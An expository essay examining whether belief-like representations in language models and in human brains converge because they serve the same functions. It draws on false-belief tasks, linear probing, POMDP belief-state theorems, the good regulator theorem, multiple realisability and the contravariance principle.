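# Do artificial and human belief representations converge because they serve the same functions?

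## Beliefs, representations and what it means for them to converge

A belief representation is an internal state, in a brain or a computer program, that has some of the functions people ordinarily attribute to beliefs. It carries information about the world, including things out of sight, and guides what the system does next. Neuroscientists look for such states in people and mice, while computer scientists look for them in artificial neural networks, especially the language models behind chatbots. Some of the states found in the two fields are similar. One explanation is that systems with the same function develop similar internal states because few other states could serve that function.

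In *Does the autistic child have a "theory of mind"?* (1985), Baron-Cohen, Leslie and Frith used two dolls to act out a story for 61 children. Sally puts a marble in her basket and leaves the room. While she is out, Anne moves the marble to a box, and then Sally comes back. The researchers asked each child where Sally would look for her marble, where it really was, and where it was in the beginning. Every child got the last two questions right. Most also answered the first correctly by pointing to the basket, but 16 of the 20 autistic children pointed to the box. When the scene was repeated and the marble ended up in the experimenter's pocket, the same 16 pointed to the pocket. The researchers attributed this to an inability to represent mental states. Whatever the right explanation, knowing where the marble was did not enable these children to tell where Sally thought it was.

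### What the word "belief" covers

Researchers use "belief" for at least three different internal states, and the marble story has a place for each.

Suppose another child was out of the room too, and knows only that Anne likes to tidy up. The best this child can do is divide their confidence between the hiding places, perhaps 0.7 on the basket and 0.3 on the box. These probabilities are an example of a belief state. *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) uses the term for a probability distribution over the hidden states of a process, given the observations so far, which a fixed rule revises with each new observation. The definition does not mention language or other people.

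A truth signal concerns claims. A child who watched the whole scene takes "the marble is in the box" to be true and "the marble is in the basket" to be false. If something inside the child differs between the two sentences, and the child's answers depend on that difference, it is a truth signal. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, describe the counterpart in a language model as an internal tag that marks a sentence as true or false, or gives it some level of confidence, and that the model uses in working out its output. (They also propose criteria that such a tag must meet before it counts as belief-like.)

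An attributed belief is a representation of what someone else believes. The child who says Sally will look in the basket has an attributed belief that conflicts with the child's own.

Evidence about one of these is not evidence about the others. Shai and colleagues trained a small network on strings of the letters A, B and C, generated by a process with three hidden states, and found belief states inside it. The strings contain no claims for a truth signal to mark, and nobody whose point of view the network could represent. The 16 children show a gap between truth and attributed belief, and *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (Steele, Wen and Han, 2026) reports one inside language models. When told that Anna believes a cup is blue and that it is really red, a capable model answers correctly about both. Steele and colleagues traced the colour to one internal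 location, which carries no mark of whether the colour is Anna's belief or the fact. Two other mechanisms, which act where the question is asked, select which of the two the model reads out, and intervening on either mechanism leaves the other largely intact. So finding the mechanism that selects Anna's belief does not locate anything that marks the model's own view of the truth.

All three states are named after ordinary belief, which philosophers mostly describe by what it does. Sally's belief that the marble is in the basket is supposed to fit the world, and it is mistaken because it doesn't. Her wish to have the marble back is not mistaken even if she never gets it. The belief also combines with her other beliefs. If she thinks everything in the basket is going home with her, she will conclude that the marble is too. And because she believes the marble is in the basket and wants it back,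 she goes to the basket. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science sorts these features into conditions on input (evidence typically produces beliefs), internal role (beliefs are used in reasoning) and output (beliefs guide action). Everyday talk treats belief as all or nothing, while formal models mostly use degrees of confidence between 0 and 1, and a belief state contains these degrees.

Functionalists go further and hold that believing something just is being in a state with the right causes and effects. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) compares this with a hard drive, which may be plastic or steel and use magnetic tape or lasers, so long as it stores and returns what the computer needs. This seems to count against convergence, because if systems that differ internally can fill the same role (philosophers call this multiple realisability), then sharing a role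 does not guarantee that two systems are alike inside. An argument from shared function to convergence therefore needs a further premise, that there are few ways to fill the role of belief.

### Looking inside a network and a brain

An artificial neural network consists of many simple units. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds them up, and passes on a result. The units are arranged in layers, and each layer works on the output of the one before. Training adjusts the weights until the final output is good. The numbers a layer computes for a given input are its activations. A layer with 64 units produces 64 activations, which researchers treat as the coordinates of a point in a 64-dimensional space to see which inputs lie close together.

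Two designs matter for work on belief. A recurrent network reads a sequence one item at a time and feeds its own previous activations back in, so those activations must hold everything it keeps of the past. A transformer, the usual design for language models, keeps activations for every earlier word, and its attention heads fetch information from them. Qwen2.5-14B, the main model studied in *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms* (Sahin, Webb and Frankland, 2026), has 48 layers with 40 heads each. After the last layer, the model gives a probability to every possible next word or piece of a word. Given "Sally will look for the marble in the", a good model gives "basket" a high probability.

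To find out what a set of activations contains, researchers commonly train a linear probe on it. Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024), in *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others*, gave a language model short stories in the Sally mould, for instance one in which a coworker swaps a barista's oat milk for almond milk and the barista either sees the swap or misses it. Each story came with a claim about the milk. For each attention head, with activations **x**, the probe computed

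p = σ(**w**·**x** + b)

where **w** is a list of weights, b is a constant and σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Zhu and colleagues fitted one set of probes to predict whether the claim was true, and another to predict whether the barista believed it. Many heads supported the first prediction. Most were no better than guessing at the second, though a group in the middle layers passed 80 percent. For a quantity that comes in degrees, such as a belief state, the same idea takes the form of a linear regression from activations to probabilities.

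Herrmann and Levinstein compare probing to working out from a brain scan alone whether a person believes a claim. A successful probe shows only that the activations contain the information. For that information to count as a representation in the sense that matters for belief, the system must also use it. To test whether it does, researchers change the activations and observe whether the output changes as it should.

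Brains are much harder to study than artificial networks, in which a researcher can read every unit exactly, rerun the same input and change any part. Functional magnetic resonance imaging measures changes in blood oxygen that accompany nerve activity in small blocks of tissue called voxels. Each voxel combines the activity of many neurons over time, so, as *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (2023) points out, it is already something like a weighted sum of individual cells' activity. Single-neuron recording detects the electrical pulses of one cell through a fine electrode. It is far more precise, but it samples a tiny fraction of the brain, and in people it normally depends on patients who have electrodes for medical reasons.

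### How alike is alike?

A functional constraint is a limit on a system's internal structure that comes from what the system must be able to do. Bosch, Sommers and colleagues (2026) note in *The Umwelt Representation Hypothesis* that photoreceptors evolved several times independently. An animal that needs a sharp image also needs some way of focusing light on its photoreceptors. Octopuses and people both have a lens in front of a sheet of receptors, though they did not inherit that kind of eye from a common ancestor. Their eyes differ in features that this task does not determine. Nerve fibres run behind the receptors in octopuses and in front of them in people, which is why people have a blind spot. Cao and Yamins (2021), in *Explanatory models in neuroscience*, make the same observation about fins, which evolved in several lineages and are alike in the features that matter for swimming.

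So we need a scale for similarity. For example, three tiny networks could each use two units to record where the marble is in the version of the story with three hiding places.

| Marble is in the | Network A | Network B | Network C |
|---|---|---|---|
| basket | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| box | (1, 0) | (0.7, 0.7) | (2, 0) |
| pocket | (0, 2) | (−1.4, 1.4) | (0, 1) |

All three carry the same information, and a linear probe could read the location from any of them. A and B also arrange the states in the same way, because B is A rotated by 45 degrees, which leaves the distances between the points unchanged apart from rounding. C recodes A in a way that loses this arrangement, putting the pocket closer to the basket than the box is. A and B still differ in their individual units. In A, one unit responds only to the box and the other only to the pocket, while in B both units respond to both.

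Real networks often stand to each other as A does to B. *Shared Representational Geometry Across Neural Networks* (2018) compared networks that had learned separately from the same data and found that a rotation or reflection accounted well for the differences between them. Individual units rarely match, though. In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) compared five copies of a language model that differed only in their random starting values. For each neuron, they found the neuron in the other copies whose activity correlated best with it over 100 million words and word-pieces, then subtracted the correlation that a randomly rotated layer would have given. In the medium-sized version, 1,253 of 98,304 neurons scored above 0.5, a little over one percent. Some fly neurons can be individually identified from one animal to the next, but *Universality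 and individuality in a neural code* reports that a large part of even these neurons' code is specific to each fly. If near-identical networks mostly fail to match unit by unit, a similar failure between a network and a brain is not strong evidence that they represent things differently.

The remaining grade is sameness of mechanism, meaning that two systems reach the answer by the same steps. It doesn't rank neatly above the other grades, because two networks can run the same steps on different units, and two systems can reach the same state by different steps. Steele and colleagues, building on work by Prakash and others, describe a language model that infers a character's belief when the question is asked, by going back to what the text says the character saw. A child who has watched the dolls has no text to go back to. Both may end up with "basket" for Sally, in states from which a probe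 could read it equally well, but this match wouldn't show whether they got there by the same steps.

### Why two systems might match

Convergence is only one possible cause of similarity. Two systems converge when the same demands push them into the same form. Bosch and colleagues explain much of the similarity between networks and brains this way, as overlap between the particular constraints on each system. They contrast this with the stronger view that all capable systems approach a single best representation of the world.

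A second cause is inheritance. Language models learn from text that people wrote, and stories like Sally's are common in it, as Sahin and colleagues point out. A model could answer correctly by using memorised stories or a template of how such stories go. If its internal states then resembled a person's, the resemblance might have come from the text. Labels can have the same effect when a network learns to sort pictures into categories that people chose. The network that learned from strings of A, B and C had no such source, so it is useful on this point despite its small size.

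Inheritance and shared demands can be hard to tell apart. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) cites recent evidence suggesting that networks may resemble one another because of structure in their data. Much of the structure in photographs comes from the world that people also see, while much of the structure in text comes from people themselves.

The way similarity is measured can also produce an apparent match. In *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks* (2019), two widely used similarity scores sometimes rated a trained and an untrained network of the same design as more alike than two trained networks of different designs. The untrained network could not do the task, so the scores must have been reflecting something about the design. Probes can mislead too. Herrmann and Levinstein describe testing probes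 that other researchers had built to detect what a model takes to be true. The probes scored over 80 percent on common facts, but only between 40 and 60 percent once the test included negated sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France." They had detected something that correlated with truth in the original sentences but not in the new ones.

### The argument for convergence

With these distinctions in place, the case for convergence runs as follows:

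1. Some tasks demand belief-like states. A system cannot do them well unless it tracks what is hidden, marks claims as true or false, or keeps another's view apart from the facts.
2. The demand limits the form that those states can take.
3. Machines and people face the same demand, so they come to share that form.
4. Because they share it, something follows about their minds, for instance that the machine has beliefs, or that the machine's workings are a guide to the brain's.

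The first step may well hold for belief states and fail for truth signals, and work on mice can't settle it for both because mice can't judge whether sentences are true. Cao and Yamins offer a general reason for the second step, the contravariance principle, which holds that harder tasks have fewer and more similar solutions. Their evidence comes from vision, though, and it is unclear whether following Sally's point of view is hard in the same way. Even if a task allows few solutions, they might contain the same information but arrange it differently. The third step needs matches that neither human text nor the choice of score can explain. The fourth step is especially awkward for functionalists. If a state's role is what makes it a belief, then a machine with a state in that role has a belief, whether or not the state resembles its counterpart in a brain.

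## Why acting under uncertainty requires belief-like memory

The first step of the argument is strongest for belief states, because mathematicians can prove that some tasks require something like them, although the proofs establish less than they first seem to.

The child who was out of the room when Anne moved the marble comes back wanting it. The basket and the box are both closed, so the scene looks the same wherever the marble is. Anything that could help the child choose has to come from the past, for instance from what classmates said on the way in.

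Computer scientists model tasks like this as partially observable Markov decision processes, or POMDPs. A POMDP has actions, observations and hidden states, linked by two tables of probabilities. T(x′ | x, a) is the chance that state x is followed by state x′ when the agent (the person or program that acts) takes action a. Z(o | x) is the chance of observing o when the state is x. The agent never sees x and has only its history, meaning its observations and actions so far.

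### From hints to probabilities

A belief state b gives each hidden state a probability in the light of that history. After an action a and a new observation o, Bayes' rule turns b into a new belief state b′:

b′(x′) = Z(o | x′) · Σₓ T(x′ | x, a) b(x) / N

The sum adjusts the old probabilities for anything that may have changed in the meantime. Z then gives more weight to the states in which the observation was likely, and N scales the results so that they add up to 1.

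Suppose the child starts at even odds, and a classmate who is right 80 percent of the time says the marble is in the box. The classmate had a 0.8 chance of saying "box" if the marble is there and a 0.2 chance if it is in the basket. That gives 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40 for the box and 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10 for the basket, so the probability of the box is 0.40/0.50 = 0.80. A second classmate, who is just as reliable and doesn't know what the first one said, also says "box". The figures are now 0.80 × 0.8 = 0.64 and 0.20 × 0.2 = 0.04, so the probability rises to 0.64/0.68, or about 0.94. If the second classmate had said "basket", the child would be back at even odds.

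This assumes that the marble stayed put. If there was a one-in-ten chance that someone switched it between the two reports, the sum in the formula first lowers 0.80 to 0.74, and the second report then raises it to only 0.92.

The child can now forget who said what, because the single number is all the next update uses from the past. Kim (2026), in *Latent State Design for World Models under Sufficiency Constraints*, restates the general result that an agent with the exact belief state, who also knows the probabilities and rewards of its task, has enough information to predict future observations and find the best action. Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, credits this result to Edward Sondik's 1971 thesis and a 1998 paper by Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, and stresses that it shows belief states are sufficient for acting optimally but leaves open whether a competent agent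 has to use them.

The child could find the marble in other ways. One is to keep a count that goes up by one for each "box" and down by one for each "basket". Each step up multiplies the odds that the marble is in the box by four, so a count of 1 corresponds to a probability of 0.80 and a count of 2 to 0.94. The count is therefore a recoding of the belief state. The child could also memorise every report and work out the odds only when it is time to choose. If no more reports are coming and the child only has to open one container, it is enough to remember which one is more likely to hold the marble.

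### The good regulator theorem

The best-known attempt to prove that a model is necessary is Conant and Ashby's *Every good regulator of a system must be a model* (1970). A regulator is anything that keeps a system in a desired condition, as a thermostat does with a room. Conant and Ashby argued that any regulator that is as successful and as simple as it can be is isomorphic with the system it regulates, meaning that the two correspond in structure. They inferred that a living brain, to the extent that it keeps its owner alive successfully and efficiently, must learn by forming models of its environment.

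Conant and Ashby's proof establishes much less. Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, point out that it covers only good regulators that are not needlessly complex. *The Algorithmic Regulator* (2025) also mentions the complaint that the definitions of "model" and "goodness" are loose. The most damaging objection concerns what the theorem counts as a model. According to Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, Conant and Ashby actually show that, under strong assumptions, an agent that makes its environment as predictable as possible must have a deterministic policy, one that always takes the same action in the same state. They then interpret this policy as a model. But a policy that takes the same action in every state is also deterministic. For example, if the weather never changes, a heater stuck at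 a suitable setting will keep a room between 19 and 25 degrees forever, even though nothing in the heater varies with the temperature.

### Learning how the world works

The jammed heater still succeeds because keeping that room warm is so easy. Later theorems therefore specify what the agent has to be good at.

Richens and colleagues consider an agent that can observe its whole environment and receives many different goals, some of them long sequences of sub-goals. A goal's depth is the number of sub-goals it contains. They measure competence by regret, the share of the best achievable success that the agent fails to obtain, and assume that regret is at most δ for every goal up to depth n.

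The choices of such an agent reveal how its environment behaves. Say a robot's grip sometimes slips, and an engineer wants to learn from the robot's behaviour how often. The engineer gives it a goal that it can meet in two ways: try the grip 100 times and succeed at most k times, or try it 100 times and succeed more than k times. The robot's first move commits it to one or the other. A competent robot will commit to "at most k" when k is high and to "more than k" when k is low. If it switches at around k = 30, the grip holds about 30 percent of the time. Repeating this for every state and action gives an estimate P̂ of each transition probability P, with an error of at most

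√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

If the true probability is 0.5 and the agent has no regret, the estimate is within 0.1 at depth 51 and within 0.01 at depth 5,001. In experiments with 20 states and 5 actions, Richens and colleagues trained agents that failed completely at some goals, which breaks the theorem's assumption. The average error still shrank roughly in proportion to 1/√n as the depth n increased.

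How much an agent's policy reveals about its world depends on how far ahead the agent plans and how many goals it has. Richens and colleagues also prove that the policy of an agent concerned only with its next step reveals nothing about the transition probabilities, even if the agent is optimal. *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (2026) puts the information about the world in an optimal policy for a single goal at N log M bits, for N states and M actions. With 20 states and 5 actions, that is about 46 bits, while the full transition table has 2,000 entries.

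An earlier theorem varies the environment instead of the goal. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, show that an agent with low regret across a large enough set of changes to its environment must have learned an approximate causal model of it. Such a model specifies which variables influence which and how strongly. Their proof covers only decisions that don't change the environment, such as classifying a picture.

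These are strong results, but they show only that the agent needs general knowledge, comparable to knowing that Anne likes to tidy up. A belief state records something about the present case, such as where the marble probably is this time, and an agent that can see everything doesn't need one. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear what an agent that observes only part of its environment would have to learn about hidden variables.

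*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends their theorem to hidden states, and its proof shows that an agent can need general knowledge of its world without needing a belief state. The goals in the proof refer to hidden states, so an agent can achieve one without ever finding out that it has. After the first move, which commits it to one branch of the goal, the agent can do no better than act at random. It needs to know the odds to choose that first move, but it never has to keep track of which state it is in. Cifuentes notes that if the goals referred to observations instead, an optimal agent would not need to know the underlying world at all.

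### Prediction as betting

Nayebi starts from what the agent can observe. A test, in his sense, is a sequence of actions plus an outcome to look out for, such as "open the box and see a marble". The agent bets yes or no, the actions follow, and it wins if it bet correctly. Let p be the probability of the outcome given the agent's history. If the agent bets yes with probability q, its chance of winning is

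V = qp + (1 − q)(1 − p)

and the best achievable chance, V*, is p or 1 − p, whichever is larger. Regret is 1 − V/V*. When p is 0.8, an agent that always bets no wins 20 percent of the time when it could have won 80 percent, so its regret is 0.75.

More generally, if w is the probability that the agent makes the worse bet, and the margin m is the distance of p from one half, then

regret = w · 4m / (1 + 2m)

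When p is 0.8, the margin is 0.3 and the fraction is 1.2/1.6, or 0.75 again. When p is 0.51, the fraction is only about 0.04. An agent can get near coin-flips wrong every time and still have low regret, so low regret is no evidence of how it handles them.

Nayebi's Theorem 2 applies this to an average over many histories and tests. Suppose an agent's average regret is 0.03, and half of the cases have a margin of 0.3 or more. Then its probability of making the worse bet in those clear cases is at most 0.03/(0.5 × 0.75), or 8 percent. The evaluation has to include some clear cases where yes is the better bet and some where no is. Otherwise an agent that always bet yes would do well, which is the same problem as with the jammed heater.

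This condition is easier to meet than the one Richens and colleagues impose, because an agent can fail badly on some tests as long as its average is good. The condition also allows agents that choose at random. Memory does not appear in Theorem 2, though. If the box were made of glass, the child could bet correctly without remembering anything.

### The cost of treating two histories alike

Theorem 5 adds the requirement for memory. In one history a classmate told the child "box", and in another, "basket". In both, the child now sees the same two closed containers. For the test "open the box and see a marble", p is 0.8 if the classmate said "box" and 0.2 if the classmate said "basket".

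Now suppose both histories leave the agent's memory in the same state. The memory is the only trace of the past that the agent can act on, so it must bet yes with the same probability q in both cases. After "box" the worse bet is no, which it makes with probability 1 − q. After "basket" the worse bet is yes, which it makes with probability q. These add up to 1 whatever q is, so on average the agent makes the worse bet half the time, and its average regret is 0.75 × ½ = 0.375. For example, always betting yes gives a regret of 0 after "box" and 0.75 after "basket", while tossing a coin gives 0.375 after each. The average regret would be higher if the probabilities given the two histories were further from one half.

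If such cases make up a fifth of the evaluation, the average regret is at least 0.2 × 0.375 = 0.075. The theorem also implies that an agent with an average regret of 0.03 confuses histories like these in at most 8 percent of cases, since 0.03/0.375 = 0.08.

To do well on such tests, an agent's internal state must differ between the two histories, even though its current observations are the same. This result holds regardless of how the agent was built or trained.

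Yamin, Deka and colleagues (2026), in *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?*, prove a similar theorem for agents that act instead of betting. They note that the agent in both papers by Richens receives the goal or the change to the environment as an input, while their own agent must work out from experience which of several hidden versions of the world it is in. They show that if two versions call for different actions at the same spot, an agent that performs nearly optimally in both must arrive there with different distributions of memory states. For example, leaving aside any discount for delay, if every good route passes through the spot, a wrong action there lowers the score by 1 point, and the agent comes within 0.1 points of the best possible score in each version, then the two distributions must differ by at least 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1.

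Yamin and colleagues tested this in ForkWorld, a small grid where a corridor forks into one arm going up and one going down. The agent knows which arm it should reach, but in half the episodes the "up" and "down" controls are swapped, and nothing at the fork indicates whether they are. After training, the researchers fitted a linear probe to each agent's activations at the fork to test whether the activations distinguished normal episodes from swapped ones.

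| Agent | Success rate | Probe accuracy on later visits to the fork |
|---|---|---|
| No memory | 0.19 | 0.50 |
| Sees the last three steps | 0.88 | 0.97 |
| Recurrent network, past positions only | 0.75 | 0.97 |
| Recurrent network, past positions and actions | 0.78 | 1.00 |

On the first visit, the probe did no better than guessing for any of these agents, because the corridor offers no evidence about the controls. An agent learns how the controls work by going a little way into one arm and coming back, and from then on the probe could read the answer from the agents with memory. The agent without memory succeeded less than 50 percent of the time, which is worse than guessing, because it often dithered at the fork until time ran out.

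The recurrent networks' failures are less informative, because a recurrent network that received the answer as an input also reached only 0.78. The failures probably reflect the difficulty of training these networks more than anything missing from their memory.

### What the theorems leave open

Both theorems require the memory to keep certain histories apart, but not to contain probabilities. Nayebi's Proposition 1 shows this with a world whose hidden state never changes and is revealed after the first action, as when someone opens the box. Suppose the marble is in the box with probability 0.6 in one version of this world and 0.9 in another. Every yes-or-no bet has the same best answer in both versions, so even the bets of an agent that always chose the best answer would not reveal which version it was in. A memory that held only "probably the box" would be enough for that agent.

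Graded choices change this. Suppose the agent must choose between betting that the marble is in the box and taking a lottery ticket with a known chance λ of winning. It should prefer the bet whenever p is greater than λ. Offer it ten such choices, with λ at 0.05, 0.15 and so on up to 0.95. An agent with p = 0.80 takes the bet eight times and an agent with p = 0.94 takes it nine times, so the share of bets taken is an estimate of p. Theorem 3 shows that with K evenly spaced thresholds and an average regret of δ̄, the mean squared error of this estimate is at most

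2δ̄ + 1/(4K²)

With ten thresholds and no regret, the typical error is therefore at most 0.05. With a single threshold, the error can be as large as 0.5, which amounts to knowing only whether p is above or below one half. Many ordinary decisions are graded in this way. For example, how much trouble the child should take to ask a third classmate depends on how sure the child already is. By assuming that predictions change linearly, Nayebi can also recover the rule that revises them after each action and observation, which is the counterpart of the Bayesian update.

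Even then, the probabilities in question are probabilities of future observations. Two hidden states that never lead to different observations need not have separate places in memory, and the same goes for any distinction that the evaluation never tests. If nobody ever asks about the colour of the marble, an agent can forget it without regret. In Yamin and colleagues' theorem, two versions of the world that call for the same action can share a memory state. Kim adds that a state which predicts observations well may still lack distinctions that matter for reward. What a competent agent has to remember therefore depends on the tasks it is competent at, and a person and a machine have to share more than the word "uncertainty" before the theorems say anything about both. (If they do share an evaluation, and neither keeps more than it needs, Nayebi derives that their memories must match up to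 recoding, which is a version of the argument's second step.)

The theorems also leave open when the agent calculates its probabilities. A memory that stores each classmate's report word for word keeps different histories distinct, so it satisfies Theorem 5 without containing any probabilities. The agent still has to bet well, but it can calculate the odds when a bet is offered. A transformer is in roughly this position, whereas a recurrent network with few units has to condense the reports as they arrive. Shai and colleagues did find belief states in a transformer, but low regret alone would not have guaranteed their presence.

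### Is it belief?

The memory in these theorems plays part of the role of ordinary belief, because it changes with the evidence and guides what the agent does. The count that goes up for "box" and down for "basket" does both. A mechanical counter wired to a betting machine would have no regret on yes-or-no bets about the marble, but few people would say that the counter believes anything.

The theorems don't require belief-like memory to play the role that beliefs play in reasoning. Sally can combine her belief about the marble with another about what is going home, and reach a conclusion that nobody has tested her on. But an agent with a separate memory for each kind of test would pass those tests just as well. Richens and colleagues prove that an agent's policy encodes a model of the world, but they don't claim that the agent uses this model to plan, and they make no claim about what the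 agent knows.

The word "belief" can be used far more broadly. Virgo and colleagues prove that an observer can interpret any good regulator as having beliefs about its environment. The observer assigns to each internal state a set of situations that the regulator supposedly thinks possible, and these sets must change over time as a reasoner's would. Even a doorstop qualifies, though it has only one internal state, so its "belief" that things are as they should be never changes. A detective is at the other extreme, with internal states that change with every clue. Virgo and colleagues accept that the doorstop's model is trivial, and hold that beliefs of this sort belong to the observer as much as to the system.

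Nayebi's theorems exclude the doorstop, because an agent with one internal state has high regret on the right tests, but they do not exclude the counter. A functionalist could reply that the counter fills a small part of the role of belief and that a richer set of tests would require more of that role. That seems right, but the reply then depends on the richer tests, and someone has to say which tests would be enough for belief.

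Error also means something different under the ordinary notion of belief. When two classmates have said "box" and the marble is in the basket, a child who believes it is in the box is wrong. A belief state of 0.94 is not wrong in the same sense, since it is exactly what the evidence supports, and an agent that does everything right will still lose the bet about 6 times in 100. The agent incurs regret for using the wrong odds, but not for losing a bet through chance.

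In these theorems, other people are only parts of the environment. For example, a test might be "wait for Sally and see her go to the basket". That outcome is likely if she was out of the room when Anne moved the marble and unlikely if she was watching, so an agent with low regret on such tests must distinguish the two histories in memory. It could do so by remembering what Sally believes, but remembering whether she was in the room would be enough.

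## When two systems that solve the same task must resemble each other

One system might solve a task by remembering what Sally believes, and another by remembering that she left the room. If every task could be solved in such different ways, two systems could share all the functions of belief and have little else in common. Anyone who argues for convergence therefore has to explain why some tasks don't allow such different solutions.

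### One role, many structures

The best-known argument that systems can do the same task without resembling each other is about pain. In *The nature of mental states* (1975, first published in 1967), Putnam argued that for pain to be a brain state, there would have to be a physical and chemical state that occurs in every creature in pain, including reptiles and octopuses, and never in a creature that cannot feel pain. The brain-state theory was also meant to cover every other mental state, so a single exception would refute it, for instance if hunger had one physical basis in mammals and another in octopuses. Putnam thought it overwhelmingly probable that such an exception exists, and he proposed a functionalist account of pain instead.

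In 1974 Jerry Fodor extended the argument to the subject matter of sciences such as economics. *Linguistics as a "special science"* (Elffers, 2019) quotes his example that people can pay with strings of wampum (shell beads), with dollar bills or by signing a cheque, and physics has no category that covers all three. Beliefs might likewise take forms that no single physical category covers. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability*, Terence Horgan went further and suggested that even one person's brain at a single moment might have several ways of realising the same kind of mental state.

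Chips and neurons are different materials, so convergence has to be a claim about organisation, meaning which distinctions the internal states draw and how the system arranges and uses them. Putnam's original argument for multiple realisability does little to challenge that claim. He held that similar behaviour gives at least some reason to suspect similar organisation, and a much weaker reason to suspect similar physical details. But by 1988, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he was also arguing that systems can share a mental state without being in the same computational state. An argument for convergence has to answer this later version.

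### Limits on what can fill a role

Shapiro (2004) defended a rival view, the mental constraint thesis, which holds that strong constraints limit what can realise a mind. He concluded that multiple realisability was much less obvious than most philosophers assumed. In *Evidence and Modality*, Polger and Shapiro argue that thought experiments about robots and aliens do not help establish it. If nobody can show that a mental state actually has more than one realiser, they argue, it should be even harder to show that it could have.

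Any two things differ in some way, so Polger and Shapiro, in *The Multiple Realization Book*, count a difference only if it affects how the two things do their shared job and exceeds the ordinary variation among things that do the job in the same way. Two corkscrews with different coloured handles fail this test because colour doesn't affect how they pull corks. A slightly longer handle does affect the pulling, but that difference is ordinary variation, so it fails too. Polger and Shapiro explain on OUPblog that a digital and an analogue watch pass.

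By this standard, a child who keeps a running count of what classmates say and a child who keeps a probability are probably like the two corkscrews. A child who memorises every report and works out the odds at the end is more like the digital watch, because that child calculates at a different time and by different steps.

Polger and Shapiro (2017), in *Bird Brains*, apply the standard to hearing. Mammals process sound in the neocortex, where the cells lie in layers. Birds have no neocortex and process sound in ball-like clusters of cells. The cells have similar shapes in both groups and connect to one another in nearly the same way, and the neuroscientist Harvey Karten concluded that they perform similar or even identical computations. If he is right, the layers and clusters are different arrangements of the same circuit, and the difference between them does not show that hearing has two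 realisers.

The example weakens the case for multiple realisability, but it doesn't show that hearing requires this circuit. Polger and Shapiro also cite evidence that the two structures evolved from one in a common ancestor, so birds and mammals may be alike because both inherited it. To show that a task limits its solutions, we need solutions that arose separately. In *Multiple Realizability and Evidence*, Polger and Shapiro also allow that some cases of neural plasticity, the brain's capacity to reorganise itself, may be genuine multiple realisation.

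### Why a harder task leaves fewer solutions

Cao and Yamins picture every possible setting of a network's weights as a point in a landscape, where height represents how well a network with those weights does the task. Training moves the network uphill. If the landscape has only one peak, any network of that design that does the task well must have the features found there. If it has many peaks far apart, which one a network reaches depends mostly on accidents of its history.

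The contravariance principle holds that harder tasks have fewer solutions. Cao and Yamins compare sorting photographs of real scenes into 1,000 categories with telling two simple shapes apart on a plain grey background. Far more networks can tell the shapes apart than can sort the photographs, so two networks that can sort the photographs are more likely to be alike than two that can tell the shapes apart.

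Cao and Yamins define one task as harder than another if every solution to it also solves the other. A harder task then can't have more solutions, and they accept that the principle is a tautology. But convergence requires the solutions to be alike, and having fewer of them doesn't guarantee that. Suppose the solutions to an easy task lie at the whole numbers from 1 to 10 on a line, and only those at 1 and 10 also solve a harder task. The number of solutions falls from ten to two, but the average distance between two different solutions rises from about 3.7 to 9. Whether the remaining solutions lie close together depends on the task and doesn't follow from the definition of difficulty.

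The definition also leaves many pairs of tasks unranked. A network that sorts photographs usually can't follow a story about Sally, and a network that follows the story may not sort photographs, so neither task is harder in this sense. Some tasks that call for belief states can be ranked, though. Graded choices between a bet and a lottery ticket are harder than yes-or-no bets, because a memory good enough for the graded choices is also good enough for the yes-or-no bets, but not vice versa.

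Cao and Yamins's main evidence comes from the ventral visual pathway, a chain of areas that primates use to recognise objects. It begins with V1, where many cells respond to edges, and continues through V4 to the inferior temporal cortex. Researchers trained layered networks to classify photographs, without any brain data, and then used each layer's activations to predict how neurons in monkeys respond to new pictures. Early layers best matched V1, middle layers V4 and late layers the inferior temporal cortex. The predictions were at least as good as those of models fitted directly to neural recordings. Untrained networks, shallower networks and neurons from other parts of the brain all predicted the responses less well.

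Cao and Yamins compare this success to the X-ray photographs that supported the double-helix model of DNA. A model could have missed the pattern in so many ways that a match would have been very surprising unless the model was roughly right. The failure of the alternatives makes coincidence unlikely, but it does not fully separate the effect of the task from that of the network's design. The builders of these networks wanted to win image-recognition contests and cared little about brains, but Cao and Yamins acknowledge that the designs may go back to earlier ones inspired by neuroscience. Yamins and Nayebi (2026) say in *Contravariance Theory* that untrained networks of a good design often predict neural responses well above chance, though usually less well than trained ones, so part of the match comes from the design.

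Biology alone often can't show whether a task has one solution or several. If only one solution evolved, it may have been the only one possible, or others may never have arisen. Cao and Yamins expect a network trained on the task to resemble the brain only if the task itself limited the possible solutions. Networks are useful because researchers can repeat the training and see whether the same solution appears.

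### Same tests, same distinctions

The first formal version of the idea uses the betting tests from which Nayebi derived the need for memory. For each history, it gives every test a label that depends on a chosen margin. If the margin is 0.3, the label is "yes" when the outcome has a probability of at least 0.8, "no" when the probability is at most 0.2, and "undecided" otherwise. The list of labels is the history's profile.

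Nayebi's Corollary 5 concerns two agents whose regret on the same tests approaches zero. It assumes that each agent's memory is minimal, meaning that histories with the same profile leave it in the same state. It also assumes that for any two histories with different profiles, the right answer to some test is a confident yes after one and a confident no after the other. Under these conditions, both memories sort the tested histories into exactly the same groups, because low regret prevents an agent from merging histories that need opposite answers and minimality prevents it from separating histories with the same profile. The two memories can then differ only in how they label the groups, so a fixed rule translates each into the other.

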